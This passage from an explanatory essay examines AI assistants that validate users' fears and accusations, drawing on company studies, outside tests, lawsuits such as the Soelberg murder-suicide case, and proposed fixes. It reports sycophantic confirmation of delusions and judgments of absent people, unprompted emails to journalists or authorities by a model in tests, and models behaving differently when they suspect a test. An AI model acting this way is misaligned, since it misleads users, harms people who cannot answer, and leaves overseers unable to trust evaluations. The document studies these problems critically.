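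Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows the mistake in treating each agreement as new evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if he is guilty ÷ chance of this reply if he is innocent)

Suppose she starts 10 percent sure that he is guilty, which is odds of 1 to 9. She assumes the assistant would agree with her 80 percent of the time if he were guilty and 40 percent of the time if he were innocent. Each agreement doubles the odds, so after five of them the odds are 32 to 9, and she is 78 percent sure. But if the assistant would have agreed 80 percent of the time either way, its agreement is not evidence of his guilt, and she should still be 10 percent sure.

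According to *Lost in Delusion* (2026), assistants reinforce delusions mainly through sycophancy, and mirroring the user's emotions can add to the effect. A good reply must also avoid calling the user paranoid or trying to diagnose them. The safety test in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) checks for this separately from whether the reply validates a delusion, for instance by endorsing the idea that the user is in danger or under surveillance.

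That test assumes the user is delusional, which an assistant cannot know. Some people really are being followed by a former partner, and an assistant that never accepted such a claim would fail them badly.

### What Anthropic found in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the problem, used 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. AI models classified the conversations so that no researcher had to read them. One category was "reality distortion potential", meaning that the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. A case counted as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information.

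About 0.076 percent of conversations were severe, or roughly 1 in 1,300. That would be about 1,140 of the 1.5 million.

Persecution was one theme among the severe cases. In those conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a plot, using phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", often over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. The users' suspicions spread to relatives, colleagues and intelligence services, much as accusations spread in witch trials, although these users named suspects freely. They also kept asking questions such as "am I crazy?", so some may have had doubts that a better answer could have encouraged.

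Sharma and colleagues gave no separate rate for persecution. The 0.076 percent also includes cases in which Claude told people they were prophets or endorsed their dangerous medical theories, so severe cases involving persecution must be rarer.

Milder distortion was more common. Conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. Claude mostly agreed too readily with what users already believed or was too precise about things nobody could know, and it seldom invented facts.

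Claude also passed judgment on people it knew only from the user's account, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". In one group of conversations, users relied on such judgments to justify increasingly aggressive actions against neighbours, relatives and institutions. These conversations resemble the case of the dog's owner more than delusions about intelligence services do. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. That figure includes conversations in which users let Claude write their romantic messages, so it does not measure scapegoating.

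In one group of about 50 conversations, users had adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs, and some appeared to have acted on them by sending confrontational messages or ending relationships. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

The study's classifier processed one conversation at a time and had no way to check whether anyone was really stalking the user, so it may have counted some true accusations as delusions. The study also covered only Claude. Anthropic says AI's influence on people's personal lives is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

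### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The same was true for values and actions.

Ratings were above average even when users had apparently adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not reflect their own values, and many of those users said they regretted it. People seem to punish an assistant for mistakes they notice, as the theory of newspapers' reputations would predict.

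This is the closest available evidence that real users reward an assistant for confirming their fears, but it is indirect. The ratings cover every kind of distortion, not just persecution. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether training would pass this preference on to the assistant. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out harmful answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A preference model, which imitates human judgments, then selected the answer it scored highest from larger and larger sets. If it had tended to score harmful answers higher, the selected answers would have been harmful more often as the sets grew.

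The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, hardly changed their share. A company that trained directly on thumbs-up ratings might get a worse result, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

Distortion became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but users also disclosed more distress, and different kinds of users may have been leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not identify a cause.

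### How many users show signs of psychosis

OpenAI and Anthropic have published similar percentages that measure different things. OpenAI estimates that in a given week, 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users send messages that suggest a mental health emergency with possible signs of psychosis or mania, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Anthropic's figure, 0.076 percent, is the share of conversations in which the assistant's replies could distort the user's beliefs, whether or not the user was ill.

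OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also puts the share of messages with such signs at 0.01 percent. The company warns that these rates could change as its methods improve, because rare conditions are hard to count. Imagine a million users, of whom 700 really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags just 0.1 percent of everyone else:

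correctly flagged = 700 × 0.9 = 630

wrongly flagged = 999,300 × 0.001 ≈ 999

The detector flags 1,629 people, more than twice the true number of cases, and most of the people it flags are well. OpenAI does not say how many of its own cases are false positives.

The number of people can also grow while the rate stays the same. The estimate of 560,000 people assumed 800 million weekly users, but ChatGPT had more than 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At an unchanged 0.07 percent, that would be 630,000 people, even if ChatGPT had not become any more harmful.

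Neither figure shows that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Some people in any large population have psychosis, and some of them will use a popular product. The term "AI psychosis", which the psychiatrist Østergaard introduced in 2023, can make the cause sound more settled than it is. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) cites evidence that a disproportionate number of the reported cases are people having their first psychotic episode. This may be because chatbots helped to set off the illness, or because doctors are less likely to look for a new explanation when a patient has a long history of psychosis.

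### Whether newer models do better

In October 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the new version met OpenAI's standards 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the August version. Clinicians also found 39 percent fewer undesirable answers from the new version than from GPT-4o. But OpenAI wrote both the test and the standards, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

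*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, used 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbots. The researchers gave each model an excerpt up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. They then discarded that reply, returned to the original conversation, and did the same for the user's next message. Another AI model judged the replies and agreed with human raters about 78 percent of the time.

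The table gives the average rate of four delusion-related behaviours, one of which is endorsing the user's delusion.

| Source of the replies | Delusion-related behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original conversations, mostly with GPT-4o | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without extended reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% |

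Every model did better than the assistant in the original conversations, partly because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the assistant behaved badly. A new attempt was likely to look better even from the same model, and GPT-4o itself fell from 86.2 percent in the original conversations to 50.3 percent in the test. The original conversations may also have involved memory or hidden instructions that the test left out. The fall from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o to 15.6 percent for GPT-5.4 is therefore a fairer measure of OpenAI's progress.

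This large improvement counts against the idea that competition must make assistants worse for frightened users. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 after the "Code Orange" and "code red" messages, while under intense pressure to keep its users, so it could evidently compete and still reduce this behaviour. The test cannot show whether OpenAI would have reduced the behaviour further under less pressure.

Progress was not steady, however. GPT-4o, which people at OpenAI credited with large increases in daily use, did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. The gap between Grok and GPT-5.4 also shows that rival assistants can respond very differently to the same person. A user whose assistant questioned a suspicion could probably find another that accepted it.

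A model with a low score in the table can still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5 percent of the replies where it should have, compared with 63.2 percent for GPT-5.4. Moore and colleagues read the reasoning that a larger Qwen model produced before answering and found that it often excused harmful replies as role-play or creative writing.

Assistants still did worse in long conversations. Each additional 100 messages of history raised the rate of delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after Moore and colleagues adjusted for how the assistant had already behaved. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the assistant failed to discourage self-harm 30 percent of the time, rising to 41.1 percent with 350 more messages. A company that tests its model only on short chats could miss much of the problem.

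The excerpts came from just 18 people, and replaying old conversations cannot show how those people would have reacted to better answers. If GPT-5.4 had challenged one of them on the first evening, that person might have calmed down or switched to a more agreeable assistant.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother

In early August 2025, according to police, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her death was officially ruled a homicide and his a suicide.

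CBS News' *Open AI, Microsoft sued over ChatGPT's alleged role* describes several hours of video that Soelberg had posted of himself scrolling through his conversations with ChatGPT. In the conversations, ChatGPT told him that he was not mentally ill, agreed that people were conspiring against him, and affirmed his beliefs that a printer in the house was a surveillance device and that his mother was monitoring him.

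He also claimed that his mother and her friend had tried to drug him through his car's air vents. ChatGPT answered, "Erik, you're not crazy," and wrote that if the two women had done it, this added to the "complexity and betrayal". Fox News' *Parents sue OpenAI, Sam Altman over teen's suicide* quotes these replies from reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. The "if" left some room for doubt, but ChatGPT still treated an extremely unlikely story as a serious possibility.

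Other parts of the account are allegations. Adams's heirs are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's delusions and helped direct them at his mother (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). They also say that it never suggested he see a mental health professional. Soelberg's estate claims that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill his mother, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

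The public chats, which are only part of the record, contain no discussion of Soelberg killing Adams or himself. Adams's heirs say OpenAI has refused to give them the rest. In April 2026 a federal judge let the Soelberg estate's case proceed alongside the other one, but did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

It will be hard to establish whether ChatGPT caused Soelberg's violence. The heirs' own lawsuit describes him as already mentally unstable when he began using GPT-4o, and police had arrested him several times, at least once as early as 2019. He might have become violent without ChatGPT, though he might also have recovered if it, or anyone else he trusted, had challenged him over those months. The chats do show that the most widely used assistant repeatedly supported a man's false accusations against his mother.

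Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports on another lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to murder him.

### Conspiracy theories and blame for whole groups

In August 2025, 404 Media and TechCrunch reported that the website of Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had exposed the instructions for several of its personas. The instructions for one, a "crazy conspiracist", told the model to be suspicious of everything, to talk like someone who spent a lot of time browsing the message board 4chan and watching Infowars videos, and to keep the user engaged with follow-up questions.

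With its conspiracist persona, xAI deliberately combined suspicion with an attempt to hold the user's attention. Nothing comparable has been reported about OpenAI, whose sycophancy seems to have been accidental. But xAI's persona was one of several, and some people who chose it may only have wanted to laugh. Its instructions did not name a group to blame. The reports also gave no figures on how many people used it, so it is evidence of what xAI was willing to offer but not of what users wanted.

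Experiments show that an assistant can weaken conspiracy beliefs as well as strengthen them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. On average, belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later.

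The model could respond to the evidence each person gave, which a leaflet or newspaper article cannot do. Tailored answers can therefore correct false beliefs as well as reinforce them.

An assistant can also persuade people of something false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. Arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief, and GPT-4o's normal safeguards made little difference.

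Participants gave better ratings to the model that promoted the conspiracy theory, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. This supports the worry more directly than Anthropic's ratings do, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the models. But the participants did not already believe the theory, so they may have enjoyed an intriguing story rather than having their beliefs confirmed. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became much less able to promote conspiracy theories.

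### Users who want reassurance

Many frightened people would much rather hear that nothing is wrong. If an assistant tells someone worried about a headache that he probably has a brain tumour, he may well stop using it, so competition for users like him should discourage alarming answers.

It could instead encourage false reassurance, such as telling a man with chest pain to relax and go to bed.

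Even accurate reassurance can also do harm. People with health anxiety worry about illness far more than their symptoms justify. Salkovskis and Warwick (1986) argued in *Morbid preoccupations, health anxiety and reassurance* that reassurance helps keep this anxiety going. It brings relief for a while, then the doubt returns and the person asks again. Treatment therefore often involves helping patients ask for reassurance less often.

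A man whose heart tests were normal might ask an assistant every night whether his heart is failing. Each time, it would give him a calm and correct answer, and he would go to sleep. None of these answers would amplify his fear, but together they may prevent him from learning to cope without them, while the company would count him as a loyal daily user.

Doctors and relatives can get tired of repeated requests for reassurance and may eventually say they have already answered, but an assistant is available at any hour and does not lose patience. It is unclear how often this becomes a problem, because neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's figures separate out people who repeatedly ask for reassurance. Anthropic found some users who consulted Claude compulsively, even about whether to shower or eat first, and became distressed about running out of messages.

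OpenAI has published an example of how it wants ChatGPT to answer a terrified user who believes aircraft are stealing his thoughts. In the example, ChatGPT acknowledges that he is scared, tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers calming exercises and suggests he talk to a professional or someone he trusts. The reply comforts him without validating the delusion. It ends by inviting him to keep talking, which may be right for a person in crisis but would be wrong for a man who asks about his heart every night.

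An assistant may therefore respond differently to dread than to blame. A person who fears an illness usually hopes to be wrong, while a person who accuses somebody often hopes to be believed. An assistant that gives users the answer they hope for would reassure the frightened person and support the accusation. If competition rewards such assistants, it is more likely to encourage scapegoating than general alarm. Some users will be exceptions, such as a patient who feels that doctors have dismissed her symptoms and wants someone to agree that she is ill.

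### Private accusations and agents that can act on them

A conversation with an assistant usually has no audience, unlike a witch trial, and this protects the person accused. When the dog's owner tells an assistant that she suspects her neighbour, no crowd hears her, no other town copies the accusation, and no court can torture him. He loses nothing if she closes the app and forgets about it.

Because the chat is private, the person being accused cannot defend themselves. In Rothenburg, Barbara Brosam could sue the villager who called her a witch. Suzanne Adams never used ChatGPT and, according to her heirs, did not know that it was telling her son she was a threat. Neighbours in a village could also contradict a rumour, but in a private chat only the user knows the accused person.

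Besides the user, only the company that runs the assistant has access to the conversation. The company can study many conversations and notice that the assistant keeps confirming accusations, as Anthropic did, but it cannot know whether a particular neighbour is guilty.

At present, users normally have to carry out an assistant's suggestions themselves. Some people in Anthropic's study sent partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and immediately regretted it. Others may have reread their drafts and deleted them. An agent with access to the user's email could send a message before the user had a chance to reconsider, and the neighbour might learn of the accusation only after other people had read it.

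AI agents can make accusations on their own. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes tests in which the model sometimes emailed journalists or the authorities after finding apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing, when its instructions told it to take initiative. Anthropic warned that this could go wrong if a user had given the model incomplete or misleading information, and a suspicious user's account of a neighbour is likely to be both.

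But an agent can also look for evidence that the user has not supplied. It could book a vet appointment, request the laboratory results, or check a week of the owner's doorbell camera recordings to see whether the neighbour came near the dog. If it did this before contacting anyone, it might clear the neighbour before he learned that the owner suspected him.

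## What AI companies can change

An AI company decides how its product responds to users' approval, which is where OpenAI went wrong with GPT-4o, though it cannot stop people from being afraid or from switching to a rival. It can also try to make careful answers as attractive as agreeable ones, and to protect people such as the neighbour, who never see the conversation.

### Giving ratings less influence

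The most direct measure is to give users' ratings less weight in training. Ratings are good evidence about things users can judge, such as whether an answer was too long or missed the question, but not about whether a neighbour poisons dogs. A company could therefore ignore users' ratings of conversations that contain an accusation or a frightening belief, and have trained raters judge the reasoning in those conversations instead. Because they aren't angry with the neighbour, these raters could judge the reasoning more impartially, though they would know no more about him than the assistant does.

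Anthropic's preference model hardly changed the share of harmful answers, which suggests that learning from human judgments need not produce sycophancy. But Anthropic only used it to choose between finished answers, and training a model on its scores might have had a larger effect.

Changing the training is not enough if the company still launches whichever version brings more people back. The company would also have to change how it chooses between versions, and probably the targets it sets for its staff.

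In Cheng and Reshidi's model, sycophancy fades as an assistant's real reliability approaches what its maker advertises. Their theory therefore suggests that a company could also reduce sycophancy by telling users plainly that its assistant cannot judge someone it knows only through what they tell it. This would cost little, but Cheng and Reshidi did not test whether such a statement would change anyone's behaviour.

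### Asking users again later

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the GPT-4o failure as a case of a system learning to please the customer immediately instead of helping her. A company could tell the two apart by asking her again later whether the response helped. If it then trained on her later judgment, confirming a false fear would win less approval.

How well a later second rating works depends on how many users learn the truth. Suppose 100 people tell an assistant that somebody is harming them, and 70 of them are wrong. If the assistant agrees with everyone, 80 people give it a thumbs-up. If it goes through the evidence with them, 65 do. A month later, the company asks them to rate the answer again, and everyone who has learned that their suspicion was false withdraws their approval of the agreeable answer.

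If 30 percent of the 70 have found out, and all of them had liked the agreeable answer, its approval falls from 80 to 59 and the careful answer wins. If only 10 percent have found out, approval falls to 73 and the agreeable answer still wins. The careful answer wins once more than about 21 percent (15 ÷ 70) have found out.

Ratings collected some time after a conversation should help more with fears about illness than with suspicions that nobody ever checks. They would also miss people who had stopped using the product, including some of those with the most to regret.

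The low ratings from Claude users who regretted acting on its advice suggest that a company could learn from users' regret, but regret takes time to emerge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and the one for its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, came three weeks later. Surveying users after a month could help improve later models, but on that schedule the results would come too late to help decide whether to launch the next one.

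### Tests before a release

A company can also test models for sycophancy and refuse to release any that do badly. Even if training had made a model sycophantic, users' liking it would then not be enough to get it released.

Anthropic runs such a test on each new model. An AI model plays the user in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and another scores the transcripts for several dozen traits. These include sycophancy and encouragement of user delusion, which Anthropic defines as extreme sycophancy with a broader disconnection from reality.

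Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different restrictions. Anthropic found this model less sycophantic overall than its earlier ones. A Claude model did the judging, so it may have missed faults it shared with the model it was judging.

Anthropic averages each score over all the sessions, although most of them have nothing to do with delusions. Suppose only 41 of the 4,100 sessions involve a deluded user, and the model gets the worst possible score, 10, in all 41 and the best, say 1, in the rest:

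average = (41 × 10 + 4,059 × 1) ÷ 4,100 ≈ 1.09

A model that encouraged every delusion would score almost the same as one that encouraged none. Anthropic itself warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. A test that could block a release would need its own set of frightened and suspicious users, and a limit the company set before anyone saw the results. Otherwise, managers could let good results elsewhere outweigh the warning, as OpenAI's did in April 2025.

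Other results from 2026 are mixed. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released up to July 2026. It found that newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less obvious cases, such as role-play about suicide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports mental health results comparable to those of the previous Opus model.

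Bad results do not always delay a launch. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Anthropic released both models and largely dealt with the problem by changing the standing instructions in its own app. This fix is quick, but it would not automatically reach products that other companies build on the same models.

Tests designed around emergencies also reveal little about how an assistant responds to someone like the dog's owner, who is worried but not psychotic. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges this gap. The company developed the test with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and wants it to cover everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as crises. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report for an October update, includes this test and another in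 which simulated users try to draw out bad replies.

Scapegoating is easier to overlook because the person harmed is not the user. Anthropic's audit measures whether a model contacts outsiders without the user's permission, so it would detect an agent that emailed the neighbour's landlord unasked. The audit also has several measures of how well the model treats its user, but none of whether it unfairly accuses an absent person.

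Long conversations are another weak point. Anthropic lists them among its audit's blind spots, along with languages other than English. Moore and colleagues found that delusion-related behaviour increased as conversations grew longer.

A model may also behave better because it recognises the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs in 43 percent of the newer Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, this does not show how the model's behaviour changed. But if it was gentler or more careful because it suspected a test, real users could get worse answers than the scores suggest.

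### A reply that takes the fear seriously

Companies can also train an assistant to give careful answers that people might like. Suppose the dog's owner writes late one evening, "She's been sick again. He was at the fence this morning. I know it's him. Should I go round there?"

The assistant could answer: "I'm so sorry. It's horrible to watch her be ill and not know why. Please ring an emergency vet now and say you're worried about poison, because some poisons need treating quickly. If you can do it safely, keep a sample of what she brought up. I can't tell from this whether your neighbour had anything to do with it. Did you see him give her anything? Could she have got into slug pellets, chocolate or someone's bins? I'd wait to speak to him until the vet has seen her."

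She might write back, "So you think I'm imagining it." The assistant could reply, "No, he was there and she's ill, and you're right to take that seriously, but I don't know whether one caused the other. If the vet finds poison, we can work out where it might have come from and whether to report it."

The assistant acknowledges her fear at once but never says that her neighbour is guilty. Calling the vet is right whether or not he is. The questions could make her more or less suspicious, depending on the answers, and the assistant asks her to postpone only a confrontation, which she could not easily undo.

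If she answered that she had seen him throw meat over the fence, the assistant should change its view and tell her that this is serious evidence. It should advise her to keep any meat that is left, tell the vet and consider calling the police. If it kept repeating "I can't tell", it would avoid the risk of being wrong but leave her without advice she needs.

Experiments by Cheng, Rathje and their colleagues give some support to combining a warm tone with balanced facts. But the participants were not in the owner's position, and some frightened users may accept only agreement.

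Making kind, careful replies more appealing could weaken the commercial incentive to validate fears, even if it worked for only some users. In the game with two companies, where 70 of 100 users choose by feeling, a company gains 20 users by validating fears when its rival does not. If half of those 70 liked a kind, careful reply just as much and divided evenly between the companies, the gain would fall to 2.5 users. A small risk of lawsuits or bad publicity would then make validation unprofitable.

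OpenAI already trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people towards professional help when appropriate. It also moves some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. These last two measures do not depend on the assistant choosing the right words, although people can presumably ignore the reminders.

### What companies have promised in writing

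Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how Claude should behave. In it, the company writes that Claude should not be sycophantic or encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's genuine interest. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to.

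The constitution also offers a test for reliance, which is whether the person would approve of it on reflection. Someone who asks Claude for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but a man who asks every night whether his heart is failing would probably say, on a calmer day, that he wished he could stop. When users want emotional support, Anthropic says that Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about their having other sources.

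The constitution has less guidance that would help the dog owner's neighbour. It says Claude should consider the wellbeing of people other than those it works for, but its example is the other side in a negotiation, who, unlike the neighbour, is there to object.

Other companies build products on Claude too, and they can give it a persona and change some of its default behaviour. Anthropic limits these changes, but in its September tests, Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to state something false when such a company instructed it to and it judged the harm to be low. A companion app could perhaps undo some of Anthropic's restraint in this way.

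Anthropic says that the constitution directly shapes Claude's training, but that Claude's answers may not always meet these standards.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the section "No other objectives", OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That is close to a promise not to profit from amplified fear. The word "non-beneficial" weakens it, though, because somebody has to decide whether an hour spent discussing a neighbour did the user any good. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that let OpenAI at least check how closely its models follow the document.

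The same commitment is the most relevant to advertising. If OpenAI keeps it, ChatGPT should not prolong a conversation or recommend a product to increase the company's income.

But the promise and the separate system for choosing advertisements concern only what ChatGPT says. A woman who fears her neighbour could still get a careful answer with an advertisement for a security camera beside it. The promise also does not obviously rule out giving staff a target for daily use, like the one in the Code Orange message.

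### Commercial reasons for restraint

Companies can have commercial reasons for restraint. Business customers can lose money if an assistant tells them what they hope to hear. A law firm, for example, needs an assistant to tell it when a client's case is weak. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the company's new models as "a new standard for professional work". Its headings cover documents, coding, computer use, security and price, but not personality.

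Business customers' demand for accuracy should help consumers somewhat, because a company that trains one model for both markets has a reason to make it accurate. But the company can still give the consumer version a more agreeable manner. A model can also be excellent at finding errors in a contract and still accept a frightened person's account of her neighbour, because the two tasks require different skills.

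Reputation is another reason for restraint, and it can suffer quickly. According to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese technology article, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called GPT-6.2 Astra basically unusable eight minutes after its release. The developer Theo Browne then published a long post on why he hated it. Although the model had just reached second place in an independent ranking, users complained that it was unstable, communicated badly and made things up more often.

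These critics were experts who tried the model on their own work and could see when it failed. Users are less likely to complain when an assistant confirms their suspicions, so a company that relied on damage to its reputation to reveal such cases might learn of one only after a tragedy.

Companies could also compete for users' trust, much as Rothenburg's councillors may have wanted their Lutheran moderation to look better than Catholic severity. AI companies seem to value a reputation for trustworthiness. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with their assistants, and they and Google DeepMind gave it special access to their systems. They may also have hoped to satisfy regulators. But companies can win customers through trust only if people can tell which assistants deserve it.

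### How restraint can fail

A company that restrains its assistant may lose users to one that does not. The Code Orange message shows that OpenAI worried about this after releasing GPT-5, but it doesn't show how many users left or whether they switched to a more agreeable assistant. The risk is greatest for products that offer little besides companionship, because people who need an assistant for work have other reasons to stay.

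Reducing sycophancy can also make an assistant unpleasant. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Mythos 5.1 was also less sycophantic than Mythos 5, but it was less warm and did worse on wet blanket replies.

The pattern appeared in two models, but each differed from its predecessor in many ways, so reducing sycophancy may not have caused the coldness. If it did, the company made things worse for some of the people it meant to protect. Someone who feels lectured by her assistant may switch to one that agrees with everything she says, or stop telling anyone about her fears.

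The most serious failure would be to dismiss a justified fear. Suppose a woman says that her husband always knows where she has been and must be tracking her phone. An assistant trained to distrust claims about surveillance might suggest that she is anxious. If her husband is tracking her, that response would leave her in danger and make her less likely to ask again.

A better reply would explain how to check which people and devices can see her location, and warn her that changing the settings might alert her husband. It could also suggest contacting a domestic abuse service from a phone he can't access. The assistant can do all this without deciding whether he is guilty. If she is wrong, she will have spent an hour checking and may be less frightened after finding nothing.

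Companies should test models on justified fears as well as false ones before release. A model that doubted everybody would get a perfect score on a test of 100 false accusations, but if 20 of the accusations were true, it would fail all 20 people who were right. Anthropic recognises this problem in general terms in its constitution, writing that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe and that paternalism is disrespectful.

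## What courts, laws and outside testing can change

A company that makes its assistant more careful can lose users to rivals that don't. Outsiders can reduce this risk by changing the costs or the rules for every company. In the game with two companies, where 70 of 100 users choose by how an answer feels, validating fears stops being the more profitable choice once the resulting lawsuits and lost reputation cost a company more than 20 users are worth. Nobody knows the real cost yet, but courts have begun to hear cases that could set it.

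### The suits over Soelberg and other users

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself, and both their estates are suing over the deaths. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, filed the first case in a San Francisco state court, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*. The bank wants a jury trial and punitive damages, which punish a defendant and are added to any compensation for losses. Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court on 29 December 2025.

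Both cases rely mainly on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. Under strict liability, the estates must show that ChatGPT was defective and caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. They also claim negligence, which requires proof that the company was careless. The bank says OpenAI stopped requiring ChatGPT to reject users' false premises and told it to keep conversations going when danger arose. If a jury agreed this was a design defect, sycophancy itself could make a company liable.

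The Adams case matters most for scapegoating because Adams never used ChatGPT. When Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case continue in April 2026, he wrote that the two cases might have different answers. ChatGPT could have contributed to Soelberg's suicide without contributing to the death of Adams, his mother, or the reverse. OpenAI might also have known about one risk and not the other, Courthouse News reports. That matters because a company can only warn of dangers it knows or should know about. So a win for the family of a user who died by suicide would not guarantee a win for the family of someone a user attacked.

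The bank's case is now part of a larger group. In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, left a thirteenth for a later judge to consider, and paused them all until a trial judge took over. The group includes the suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. The lawyers who asked for coordination argued that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to create dependence, through features such as memory of intimate details, a human-like manner and "heightened sycophancy". According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, the families are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

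In a case about the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument might be weaker if a user had spent months describing a particular enemy, although an employee or an automated system would still have had to notice.

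A court can also act before anybody dies. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. OpenAI says it suspended the account when it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer says the company had refused to act for months. The woman could go to court only because she already knew she was in danger, which Adams's heirs say Adams did not know.

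### How much a lawsuit costs a large company

Damages for individual deaths may be too small to change a large company's incentives. Suppose consumers bring OpenAI $20 billion a year, about half its revenue, and that this corresponds to its 50 users in the game. Each user is then worth $400 million. If the 12 coordinated cases cost the company $50 million each, an invented figure, the total would be:

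12 × $50 million = $600 million = 1.5 users

That would outweigh the gain from validating fears only if fewer than 51.5 percent of users chose an assistant by feeling. In one experiment, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic assistant. At that share, validating fears would gain 4.6 of every 100 users, worth about $1.8 billion.

State governments could impose much larger costs. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging among other things that ChatGPT encourages paranoia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing their delusions. Florida had already sued in June, and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports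 that the eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. They are suing under consumer protection laws, which typically let a state seek a penalty for each violation without proving that the product caused a particular death.

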